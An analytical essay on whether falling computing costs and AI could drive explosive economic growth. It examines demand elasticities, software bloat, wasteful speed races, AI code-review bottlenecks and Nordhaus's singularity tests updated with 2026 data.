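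The knife-edge example gives a rough check on their timescale. If the rest of the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, computing would need a share of about a quarter to bring total growth to 10 per cent. Starting from a 3 per cent share, with an elasticity of 1.5, computing would take nearly 14 years to reach that level. A faster fall in the price of computing would shorten the wait, but an elasticity high enough to transform the economy eventually might not produce double-digit growth by the early 2030s.

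### Does every field become an information technology?

Kurzweil answers the bottleneck argument by predicting that the slow fields will also become information technologies and then improve at computing's pace, as communications and photography did. But a field can still stop contributing to growth after it becomes digital.

Once photographs became digital, people could take thousands at almost no extra cost. If they take more pictures but spend less on photography, its share of the economy falls, and further improvements add less and less to growth. One of Quiggin's readers objected that digital photography had merely replaced film, creating jobs in one industry while the other lost them. That is a fair point about the wider economy, though it ignores the gain to people who take pictures. Quiggin presents digital expansion and nearly free computing as alternatives, but a single field can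 go through both. For fast growth to continue across the economy, new fields would have to become digital as quickly as the old ones became cheap.

Medicine is a harder test because sequencing has become an information technology, but drug discovery as a whole has not behaved like one. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. It halved between 17 and 18 times in 21 years, much faster than Moore's law.

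*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, found that, after inflation, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. They called this "Eroom's law", with "Moore" spelled backwards, because the trend is the opposite of Moore's law. Efficiency fell about 80-fold over the period, even though researchers' tools became much better.

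Weak links explain part of this. Sequencing helps researchers find possible drug targets, but most drugs that enter human trials still fail, and a trial takes as long as patients take to recover or get worse. A laboratory that finds ten times as many drug candidates can spend more on failures unless it also gets better at choosing among them.

Scannell and colleagues also blamed stricter regulation and the "better than the Beatles" problem, which is that a new drug has to improve on all the successful old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. If they are right, some of the decline comes from past success and does not show that biology is resistant to computing. A 2020 analysis that Scannell co-wrote found that the decline had stopped around 2010 and had since partly reversed.

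Quiggin thought in 2005 that nothing from recent biotechnology was remotely comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 and the new weight-loss drugs now make that judgement look too harsh, but they don't show that medicine is improving as fast as DNA sequencing. For Kurzweil to be right about drugs, computers would have to predict a drug's effects in a patient well enough to replace much of the testing, which is harder than storing the patient's genome.

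### What AI spending suggests

In 2005 Quiggin estimated that the elasticity was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot". Information technology's share of investment had grown significantly, but the part of the economy that it mainly drove was still small. In November 2026 he wrote that the elasticity had been so close to one for decades that the sector's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant. As the table shows, elasticities of 1.0 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart over a couple of decades.

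The AI boom has greatly increased investment in computing. *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the sector's capital spending at more than $700 billion. That is over 2 per cent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, although some of the money goes abroad and much of it pays for buildings and power. Sales of AI chips alone were running at $240 billion a year at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, or about 0.2 per cent of world output.

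A simple calculation from Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025 gives an elasticity of 4, which is impossibly high. Buyers got 2.5 times as much performance per dollar and bought 40 times as much computing power. If that pattern continued, another 2.5-fold improvement would raise spending on AI chips to nearly $4 trillion a year, and a further one would raise it to more than half of world output. Companies bought more chips mainly because AI models had improved and they expected customers to pay for those models, so they would have bought more chips even at the old price.

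Companies also invest in anticipation of demand that may not arrive. The Los Angeles Times reports an Allianz estimate that AI investment is growing nearly 46 percentage points faster than AI sales, compared with a gap of 32 points in the 2001 telecoms bust. Users' spending on AI is therefore better evidence for Quiggin's argument than companies' spending on data centres.

Much of the debate about users concerns the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's total use of coal, because so many more people would find engines worth running. In AI, people often use the term to mean that total spending on tokens rises when their price falls, which happens only if the price elasticity of demand is above one.

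In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the short-run elasticity directly, using data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service where developers can buy access to many different models. Their preliminary estimate was just above one, which they thought left limited scope for a Jevons effect.

Lisk (2026) estimated an average price elasticity of demand of 0.78 for groups of models on OpenRouter over 27 weeks. Demand for AI as a whole is probably less elastic, because some of the usage a group gains by cutting its price comes from its competitors. But neither estimate covers the years people may need to find new uses, so the long-run elasticity could be much higher.

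In OpenRouter's figures for 2026, token use had risen 44-fold during the year and spending on tokens 7.6-fold, according to 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), which relays a MarketWatch report. The elasticity OpenRouter calculated fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter, then to 1.2 in the fourth.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, cites the same data as evidence that spending is flattening and the elasticity is falling toward zero. This is a mistake because, by the formula for spending, the elasticity is one if spending stays flat while prices fall. If it were zero, the 13-fold fall in token prices that Kedrosky mentions would have cut spending 13-fold.

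Quiggin links to Kedrosky's chart when he says that the less dramatic outcome now looks a bit more plausible, though nobody can tell for sure. In that outcome, AI transforms a few fields such as coding, most of the money invested in data centres is lost, and the boom comes to "a shuddering halt". The chart supports his warning to investors, who have paid for data centres on the assumption that revenue will keep rising quickly, but it doesn't show that cheaper computing has stopped adding to growth. An elasticity near one is Quiggin's middle case, in which computing keeps its share and continues to add to growth at the same rate.

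Other figures show spending still rising. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much. These figures imply that the average price fell by 58 per cent, but he gives 43 per cent, so they need some care. Fortune (2026) reports that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, which the economist Torsten Slok called the Jevons paradox in action. That doubling comes from an index that its maker, Silicon Data, describes as a proxy for what buyers are willing to pay at the margin, so it does not reliably measure total spending.

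All these figures mix the response to lower prices with the response to better models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in a 2026 journal article with the same main title that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Firms have used part of the saving to move to better models. According to a passage from the article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A firm that moves to a better model may pay more per token, so a chart of average token prices would understate the improvement in what firms get for their money.

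Token use can also rise while computing use falls, if developers switch to smaller models, and developers can generate tokens that do nothing useful. An elasticity for tokens therefore can't simply replace the one for computation in Quiggin's argument. Nordhaus has tested the singularity hypothesis against economy-wide statistics, using a related measure, the elasticity of substitution.

If the elasticity for all computing settled at 1.2, computing's share would rise from 3 to 11 per cent in twenty years at the pace of Moore's law. It would then add almost four percentage points a year to growth. With the rest of the economy growing at 2 per cent, total growth would be between 5 and 6 per cent, slightly above the baseline that Moll and Imas call massive.

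## How can computing gains be used up without benefit?

People can buy much more computing and be little better off. Programs may become less efficient as machines get faster. Competitors may buy faster machines only to keep up with one another. And when one stage of a job speeds up, it may produce more than the next stage can handle. Researchers have measured cases of all three, but nobody has worked out what share of all computing gains is used up this way, so the cases don't show that most of them are.

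### Slower software on faster machines

In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth published the rule that programmers now call Wirth's law, though he credited it to Martin Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Intel's processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993. But while a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory around 1970, one needed about 100 times as much by 1995 for the same basic job of inserting, deleting and moving text.

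Wirth's law is easier to defend in a weaker form, that software uses up part of what hardware gains. Taken literally, the law means every task takes longer on a new computer than on an old one, which is untrue. Wirth offered it partly as a joke and wrote that nobody could prove or refute laws of this kind.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, used a similar argument against Kurzweil and others. In *One Half a Manifesto*, first published by Edge in September 2000, he described a program that indexed the files on his laptop to make them searchable. Ten years earlier this had taken about an hour, but now it had to run overnight on a far faster machine. Lanier said this was because many problems become more than twice as hard when the amount of data doubles, disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections, and new code had to work with a growing amount of old code. He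 acknowledged that speech recognition and translation had improved.

The indexing example is weaker than it looks because the newer laptop probably had far more to index. James Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, reports that the data IBM could fit on a given area of disk grew by 60 per cent a year from 1991 to 1997 and then doubled every year, a total increase of about 130-fold by 2000. If Lanier's files had grown that much and the program took eight times as long, it was indexing roughly 16 times as much per hour.

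Lanier also wrote that computers responded more slowly to a keypress than they had fifteen years before, but he gave no measurements. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu used a high-speed camera to time the delay between a keypress and the character's appearance on the screen. The delay was 30 milliseconds on an Apple IIe from 1983 and 200 milliseconds on a Windows desktop from 2017, whose processor ran thousands of times as fast. The 2002 iMac took 70 milliseconds with Apple's old operating system and 120 with the new one.

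Keyboards and screens also add delays, so software isn't the only cause. A custom-built PC with a very fast screen took only 50 milliseconds to show a typed letter. Handling a keypress is also one of the least demanding things a computer does. The 2017 desktop may be slower than the Apple at showing a letter, but it can do many things the Apple couldn't do at all.

### How much speed a rewrite can recover

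Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) showed in *There's plenty of room at the Top* how much of a computer's power a simple program can leave unused. They wrote a program to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers, rewrote it several times, and ran every version on the same 18-core machine.

| Version of the program | Running time | Speed compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | 1 |
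| Java | 40 minutes | 11 times |
| C | 9 minutes | 47 times |
| C, split among the processor's cores | 70 seconds | 366 times |
| The same, reorganised to make better use of fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,727 times |
| The same, with instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.1 seconds | 23,224 times |
| The same, with those instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,806 times |

The total gain is about 16 doublings, equal to 32 years of Moore's law. The first version achieved 0.0006 per cent of the machine's peak performance, according to the programming site BestHub.

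This is a dramatic example, but few people would multiply large grids in plain Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), which describes a similar test, warns that Python is completely unsuited to the task and that the ratios are therefore exaggerated. In practice, Python programmers call libraries written in C or C++, and so avoid much of the waste without rewriting anything.

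Changing the language from Python to C accounts for only the first 47-fold gain. The remaining gain of about 1,300-fold comes from fitting the program to one particular processor, which takes rare skill. The final version already reached about 40 per cent of the machine's peak, leaving room for at most another 2½-fold gain. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that better software will bring substantial gains as chips stop shrinking, but that they will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". People can therefore later recover some of the computing power that inefficient software wastes, but not at a steady exponential rate.

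### What the overhead buys

Users get something in return for much of this overhead. The original IBM PC showed 25 lines of 80 characters in a single colour. By 2008 a cheap computer drew more than a million pixels in full colour, so it needed far more computation to display the same text. Microsoft Word checked spelling and grammar in the background, which Larus had come to regard as essential. Wirth complained that customers paid for every feature and used very few. Larus replied that one person might use only a tenth of the features in Microsoft Office, but that all of them were reputedly used by someone.

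Some of the overhead makes programs safer. In a research operating system coincidentally named Singularity, checks against certain common memory errors slowed programs by about 4.5 per cent. Other overhead saves programmers' time. Larus wrote a one-line program in C and again in C#, a newer language that makes programming faster and less error-prone. The C# version used about five times as much memory, but computers had improved by far more than that since C appeared in the 1970s. Larus couldn't say how much of the total went to features, safety or waste, because nobody had kept systematic measurements.

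Whether overhead is worth accepting depends on how often a program runs and who waits for it. Suppose the seven-hour Python program costs $1 an hour to run, and a programmer who earns $100 an hour needs ten hours to make it fast. The rewrite costs $1,000 and saves about $7 a run, so it pays for itself only after 143 runs. Someone who needs the answer once and can wait overnight is better off running the slow version.

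Developers who choose to release slower software don't always bear the consequences. If a developer's shortcut makes a million users wait an extra second each day, those users lose about 278 hours a day in total, while the developer loses nothing unless customers leave. Users may even have to buy new computers just to keep doing the same tasks, such as writing letters. According to the US National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), programs made for one generation of computers may be impractical on a machine a tenth as fast, which encourages people to replace their hardware every three to five years.

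### Races for a fixed prize

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within thousandths of a second. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, examines what this speed achieves. It compares two investments that track the S&P 500 index of American shares: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one jumps, the other takes a moment to follow, and a fast trader can profit by buying the cheaper investment and selling the more expensive one.

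The typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The typical profit on each one hardly changed, and the number of opportunities depended mainly on how much prices were moving. The total profit available from this one pair of investments was estimated at about $75 million a year. Faster machines raised the speed a trader needed to capture that profit but didn't reduce it. One company spent about $300 million on a new cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

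Prices in New York did catch up with Chicago about 90 milliseconds sooner, which is worth very little to someone saving for retirement. The race for speed also costs ordinary investors money. Fast traders profit by trading with whoever is still offering the old price, and people who offer prices protect themselves by charging everyone slightly more to trade. Computers had earlier made trading much cheaper by replacing human dealers, so the objection applies only to the last few milliseconds. Budish and his colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them together at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Traders would then compete on price, and a slightly faster connection would rarely help.

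Bitcoin absorbs computing gains by design. Its "miners" compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger by making guesses until a guess passes a test, and the winner receives new bitcoins. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the test's difficulty to keep the average at one block every ten minutes. If total computing power doubled overnight, blocks would arrive every five minutes for about a week and then every ten minutes again. The miners' combined power passed a billion billion guesses a second in early 2016 and a thousand times that in 2025. Blocks arrive no faster, and new bitcoins appear more slowly because the rules halve the reward about every four years.

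The extra power does provide some security. Anyone who controls more than half of it can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice, so a large network is hard to attack. But the security depends on how much it would cost to match the miners' equipment, not on how many guesses they make. Suppose the miners own $10 billion worth of machines, and a new chip makes ten times as many guesses for the same price. Once they have replaced their machines, an attacker still needs about $10 billion worth of equipment. Specialised chips help to keep out attackers who have only ordinary computers. Beyond that, even a thousandfold improvement in chips leaves the network about as secure as before unless miners also spend more.

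Competition wastes computing gains when the prize stays the same size however much computing the competitors use. Phone makers also compete, but their customers get better phones as a result.

### More code than people can review

AI has sped up programming more than most kinds of work, and researchers can track what happens to the extra code. Programmers usually submit changes as a "pull request", which colleagues check before adding it to the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

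He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. By their main estimate, AI had raised output by 46 per cent. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18 per cent, though the researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

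The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also commented on far fewer of them. Even so, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to completion.

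Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence against faults that take months to appear. The study also didn't measure what the added code was worth. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since this company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending.

At one company, monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19, which is still much less than an engineer's time costs. The company had enough money for computing but was short of people to read the code.

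Open-source projects, where anyone can inspect the code and propose changes (pull requests), sometimes avoid a review backlog by skipping review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that pull requests written by people with AI help closed faster than those by people or AI alone, and that most closed without explicit review.

### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code through to public release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, then measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A "commit" in the table is a set of changes that a developer saves together.

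| Output | Increase with autocomplete alone | Increase with all AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 30% |

Lines of code increased partly because AI writes wordy code, but that can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

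The model applies the weak-link argument about whole economies to a single product. If the output of one stage is multiplied by A, the output of the next is multiplied by (0.75A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files changed, close to the actual 1.51. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59 per cent.

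But the limit isn't permanent. The formula fits autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Newer AI agents also put changes together and submit them, and they raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts. Demirer told MIT Sloan's Brian Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that companies could also adapt by using smaller teams and moving resources to the later stages.

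More new software has reached the public, but people have not used more of it. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled from its 2023 level, and the number of new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline. Yet total ratings of new iPhone apps and total downloads of new Android apps, counted over each app's first three months, were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

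Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. They conclude that the extra apps did not benefit users through better choice either, but the figures don't establish that. The share with at least ten ratings fell by a third, from about 21 to 14 per cent, while the number of new apps had at least doubled by April 2026. If the share was still about 14 per cent then, more new apps were reaching ten ratings than before. An app that never gets ten ratings may also be valuable to a family or small shop that relies on it.

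Three months is a short time for people to discover a new app, and they have limited time to use apps, however good the new ones are. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. A firm that uses AI to build a better stock-control system may benefit a great deal without adding to app releases or downloads.

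## Do economic statistics show a singularity approaching?

If a firm's in-house software helps it produce more from the same labour and capital, national statistics should eventually record the gain. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) used such statistics to look for an approaching singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20 per cent a year, fast enough to double the economy in less than four years. He derived six warning signs from a growth model and found weak evidence of two in American data. Even those two suggested that the singularity was about a century away. Some of the signs look stronger in 2026, but economic growth is still ordinary.

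### How easily machines replace labour

The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. For capital and labour, it is the percentage increase in capital per worker when capital becomes one per cent cheaper relative to wages. Suppose computers become 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 5 per cent more computing per worker, so spending on computers falls relative to the wage bill. If it is 1.25, they use about 12.5 per cent more, and spending on computers rises relative to the wage bill.

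Nordhaus's model economy has only two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The growth of output is a weighted average of the growth of the two:

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L).

If the productivity of each unit of capital grows by 10 per cent a year, the amount of capital by 5 per cent and labour not at all, output grows by 5 per cent a year when capital's share of income is one-third and by 12 per cent when it is 80 per cent. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, capital's share keeps rising as capital improves. Output growth therefore accelerates even though the rate of innovation, measured by growth in capital's productivity, stays constant.

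A second effect strengthens the first, because firms build capital out of output and can add it faster when output grows faster. Once α is close to 1, the growth rate of output equals g(A) plus a term that grows at the rate g(A). If g(A) is 10 per cent a year, that term doubles every seven years. This is the double exponential growth of Kurzweil's model, so Nordhaus's "unbounded" growth is still finite on every date.

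The dividing line is one, as it is for Quiggin's elasticity of demand. Below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero and output per worker stops growing. At exactly one, growth settles at a steady rate.

Nordhaus's example has an elasticity of 1.25, a constant amount of labour, and technology that makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart only after about 70 years, because capital's share responds weakly to the amount of capital. The ratio of capital's share to labour's is proportional to (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where σ is the elasticity, so the exponent in his example is only 0.2. The table shows how much AK/L, the effective capital per worker, must increase to raise capital's share from one-third to 80 per cent. Growth in Nordhaus's simulation passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share is about 80 per cent.

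| Elasticity of substitution | Increase needed in effective capital per worker | Time needed at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6 billion-fold | 152 years |
| 1.25 | 32,768-fold | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 512-fold | 42 years |
| 2 | 64-fold | 28 years |

The last column assumes steady, continuous growth. In the full model, capital accumulates faster over time, which would shorten the longer waits somewhat. Even so, a modest change in the elasticity moves the date by decades.

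In the example, workers' share of income tends to zero, but their wages are growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80 because labour is still useful and very scarce relative to capital. This depends on machines being imperfect substitutes for people. If machines can perfectly replace one group of workers, that group's wages fall along with the price of machines. Nordhaus mentions the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for adding columns of figures quickly until adding machines made their skill worthless.

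### The six tests

Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Such a shift could raise growth, but only up to the growth rate of the fastest-improving industry. Using 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, he found a slight shift the other way, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Computers were an exception. Their prices fell by about 10 per cent a year relative to other goods after 2000, and their share of spending rose from 2.0 to about 2.6 per cent in a decade. A shift of that size adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

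His six main tests concern production. The model requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and economists disagree about whether it is. The estimates he reviews include 0.7 for American manufacturing and about 1.25 for a large set of countries. His own estimate for American business from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 assuming that technology has improved capital and labour equally, but 0.66 allowing for a steady bias towards one of them. He calls the result ambiguous. For information capital alone, the elasticity was above one from 1929 to 2015, but for computers it was 0.6 after 2000.

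The second test is whether productivity growth was rising, and it was not. American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus adds that a rise would have been weak evidence of a singularity, since productivity can grow faster for many other reasons.

Capital's share of income did rise, as the thesis predicts, by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and almost 0.5 after 2000. At the later rate, the share would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus counts all income that isn't pay for labour as capital income, including rent and some of what self-employed people earn from their own work. He admits that nobody understands the increase well enough to attribute it to computers.

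For the fourth test, he compared capital with output. In his model, capital corrected for quality should grow faster and faster relative to output as the economy fills up with better machines. The actual ratio had fallen slowly since 1960. Information capital had grown relative to output, but it was too small a part of total capital to matter.

The fifth test is whether information capital is becoming a larger share of all capital. Its share had been rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, though the share of computers and similar equipment had recently declined. Nordhaus extended the overall trend and found that information capital would not reach 80 per cent of all capital within the next century.

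Nordhaus last tests for progress that statisticians have missed. If airlines bought computers that were improving much faster than the official figures show, they would produce more with what looks like the same equipment, and measured productivity in aviation would grow unusually fast. He looked for this pattern in industries outside information technology and did not find it on a broad scale.

Nordhaus changed some of the tests between drafts. Futurism reported seven signs in the first version, from 2015, including an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six, including falling capital prices and accelerating wages. The 2017 version replaces both with tests of substitution and unmeasured progress. His published 2021 article has the same six tests as the 2017 version. Its opening, reprinted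 in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), describes the conclusion as "tentative" and offers the tests as early warning signs.

### Can past data reveal a new kind of technology?

Robin Hanson thought the results counted against the model. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he pointed out that the data had the wrong sign for four of the model's six predictions, and that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution below one. He still praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fit the data better.

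Hanson draws a more cautious conclusion than "the Singularity is not near". Data that contradict a model give little support to any date calculated from it, including a distant one. They also don't rule out other routes to very fast growth. Nordhaus's model, for instance, assumes a fixed rate of innovation, so it cannot describe machines that speed up innovation.

A more basic problem is that the elasticity of substitution can change with technology. The estimates come from machines that could replace clerks and welders but not nurses or managers. A machine that could also do those jobs would raise the elasticity, and data from before its invention could not show this. Nordhaus distinguishes between reducing labour and eliminating it. An airline doubles its output per pilot when it goes from two pilots to one, but when it goes from one to none, labour no longer limits output. He also thinks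 people may keep inventing new tasks for themselves as machines take over the old ones, unless machines also do the work of automating tasks.

The results also depend on the period studied. The steady growth that Jones described covers only 150 years. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world economic growth has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. Nordhaus's productivity data start in 1890, so they exclude the earlier acceleration. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion agreed that the tests were evidence against an early singularity. But he thought that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, and that the recent stagnation might delay a singularity by 20 to 40 years rather than rule it out.

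Economists using these tests would detect a large break sooner than a small one. Suppose growth in output per hour typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points in any one year, and a new technology raises the average by one point. With the usual margin of two standard errors, an economist would need about nine years of data to be reasonably sure of the change. If the technology added ten points, one year would be enough. Economists could therefore identify an explosion in growth quickly, but only after it had begun. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no explosion was under way by 2014, but much weaker evidence about what a technology invented afterwards might do.

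### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the six tests and adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Position in 2026 |
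|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | Stanford leaves it out as too hard to track |
| Faster productivity growth | No | No break from recent levels |
| Rising share of income for capital | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
| Faster growth of capital relative to output | No | Stanford leaves it out because the direction is unclear |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, slowly | Still rising, now including equipment |
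| Signs of unmeasured progress | No | Stanford plans to add it |

Stanford's researchers rate the evidence from an indicator as "strong" if its actual value exceeds 95 per cent of the values they simulate for what it might have been if its trend had stopped in 2010. An indicator can therefore be rated strong if it has kept rising at its old pace. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets are both rated strong, and the researchers describe each as continuing a historical trend. If nothing had changed since 2010, one would still expect two or three of the 12 indicators to rate as mild or strong by chance. Six do, though several of these measure closely related things.

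Output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) gives 2.1 per cent a year since late 2019 for American businesses outside farming, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that preliminary third-quarter figures raised the recent average to 2.2 per cent. At that rate, output per hour would double in 32 years instead of 47. But growth has also averaged 2.1 per cent since 1947, so the recent increase is a return to normal, and the period since late 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT existed.

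The latest quarter looks better still, with output per hour rising at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a much more ordinary increase over the whole year. The productivity figure may go up, since RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that economic growth for the quarter was revised from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, but it would still be far from 20 per cent. The wage test from the 2015 draft also still fails, because hourly pay rose by only 1.0 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter.

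Workers received 53.0 per cent of business output in that quarter, which the Bureau called the lowest share since its records began in 1947. By Nordhaus's definition, that leaves 47.0 per cent for capital, slightly more than the 45 per cent or so that his trend implied by now. From 47 per cent, the same trend would reach 80 per cent around 2097, about three years earlier than he calculated. The two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, since the Bureau often revises its data.

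The clearest change is in equipment. Nordhaus found that computers and similar machines were becoming a smaller part of the capital stock, but by 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had found that their share of business equipment was back to its early-2000s level. New investment has been even more concentrated in these machines. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. The 92 per cent figure overstates their importance, because much of the equipment was imported and GDP excludes imports. It also measures what firms spent on the machines, not what they later produced with them.

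Official prices for computing equipment are a poor test of how fast computing is improving. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018), David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that the performance-adjusted prices of Intel's processors fell by more than 40 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10 per cent a year. Intel had stopped cutting the prices of older chips when it released better ones, so an index that followed the same chips over time missed most of the improvement. The memory shortage of 2026 adds another difficulty because it can raise computer prices without any slowdown in technology.

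Two of the tests depend on details of the theory. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves out the ratio of capital to output because, in an economy driven by capital, each machine would eventually produce more and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's equations give the same result, unless statisticians count a better computer as more capital, as he did. The lab also expects real interest rates to rise before a growth explosion, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. It rated interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition and as mild evidence by July 2026. Nordhaus wrote that interest rates would fall to zero, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which each unit of capital yields more every year.

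### Solow's paradox and free goods

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in American output per hour then rose to about 2.8 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, and many economists thought that computers had finally started to raise productivity. From 2005 to 2015 growth averaged only 1.3 per cent. Some people in Silicon Valley, including Google's chief economist Hal Varian, argued that the official figures missed much of what the industry produced.

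As of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not explicitly adjust phone prices for better quality. By the estimate Nordhaus cites, the camera in an iPhone 6 cost Apple about $20, and it was about as good as a separate camera that cost $100 to $200. He valued all the extra photographs people took at roughly $25 billion a year, which is only about 0.1 per cent of American GDP.

Nordhaus also explains why most errors in measuring information technology don't hide much growth. Businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology in 2002, and if a computer helps a bakery to make more bread, the statistics include the extra bread even if they undervalue the computer. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points every year, which he considers an upper limit, they would miss about 0.25 points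 of growth in the whole economy. His draft gives 0.025, apparently by mistake. An error of 0.25 points isn't negligible, since it is about a sixth of the slowdown after 2004.

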